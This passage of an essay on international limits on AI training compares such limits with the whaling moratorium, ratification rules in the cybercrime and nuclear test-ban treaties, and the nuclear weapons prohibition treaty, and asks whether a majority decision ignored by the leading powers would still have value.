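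Japan tried several of these ways to escape limits on whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling, just over the three-quarters majority it needed. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union formally objected, which exempted them. Norway resumed commercial whaling under its objection in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters, but it kept killing whales under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exception. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

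The suspension still worked fairly well, because most countries stopped whaling and catches fell sharply. But Japan changed its position in the 1980s under pressure from a stronger country, and no country has comparable power over the United States on AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan might come closest through their control over chipmaking, if the two governments were willing to use it together against an ally.

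If the United States voted against a limit on training and ignored it, the limit would cover at most about a quarter of the known AI computing power. China would probably refuse as well, because it would have to restrain its companies while American ones carried on. The limit would then cover only the remaining states, which have about 10% of that computing power.

Ratification thresholds can protect states from being bound while their rivals stay out. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Consultation* reports that in talks on the UN's cybercrime treaty, Mexico proposed requiring 60 ratifications to ensure broad support, Russia proposed 30 for speed, and others preferred the draft's 40. For a limit on AI, which states ratify matters more than how many. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, including China and the United States, and is still not in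 force. An AI treaty that named only those two would have a better chance of entering into force, but either could block it.

### The value of a decision that powerful states ignore

Some advocates would argue that a representative decision has value even if powerful states ignore it, because it establishes what most of the world thinks is right. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers some evidence. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the negotiations. The treaty needed only 50 ratifications to take effect, which it did in January 2021, and it has more than 70 parties.

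The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has not visibly restrained the nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. The treaty has had smaller effects, though. Some banks and pension funds have cited it when they stopped investing in nuclear weapons makers, although campaigners had been pressing them to do so for years. In October 2020 the United States wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw, which suggests that it thought the treaty could do some harm.

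The treaty is an imperfect test of the reply, because its supporters made up a much larger share of the world's states than of its people. The 122 supporting states were 63% of the UN's members. But the nine nuclear-armed states, which have about 46% of the members' population, did not take part, and neither did Japan, Germany, Türkiye and most other American allies, so the supporting governments represented less than half of humanity. A decision backed by most states and by governments representing most people would be harder to dismiss. To reach a majority of people, it would probably need the support of India or China.

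A decision about AI could also have more practical effect without the leading states than the nuclear treaty has had. Leading AI companies sell to countries that have no such companies of their own, whereas nuclear weapons never had a market in countries without them. If 120 states refused to buy models trained in breach of a limit, or to host data centres for their developers, those developers would lose revenue. That might persuade a company to comply, though probably not a government that believed it was in a race. The 120 states would also lose access to some of the most capable models, so many might not enforce the ban for long.
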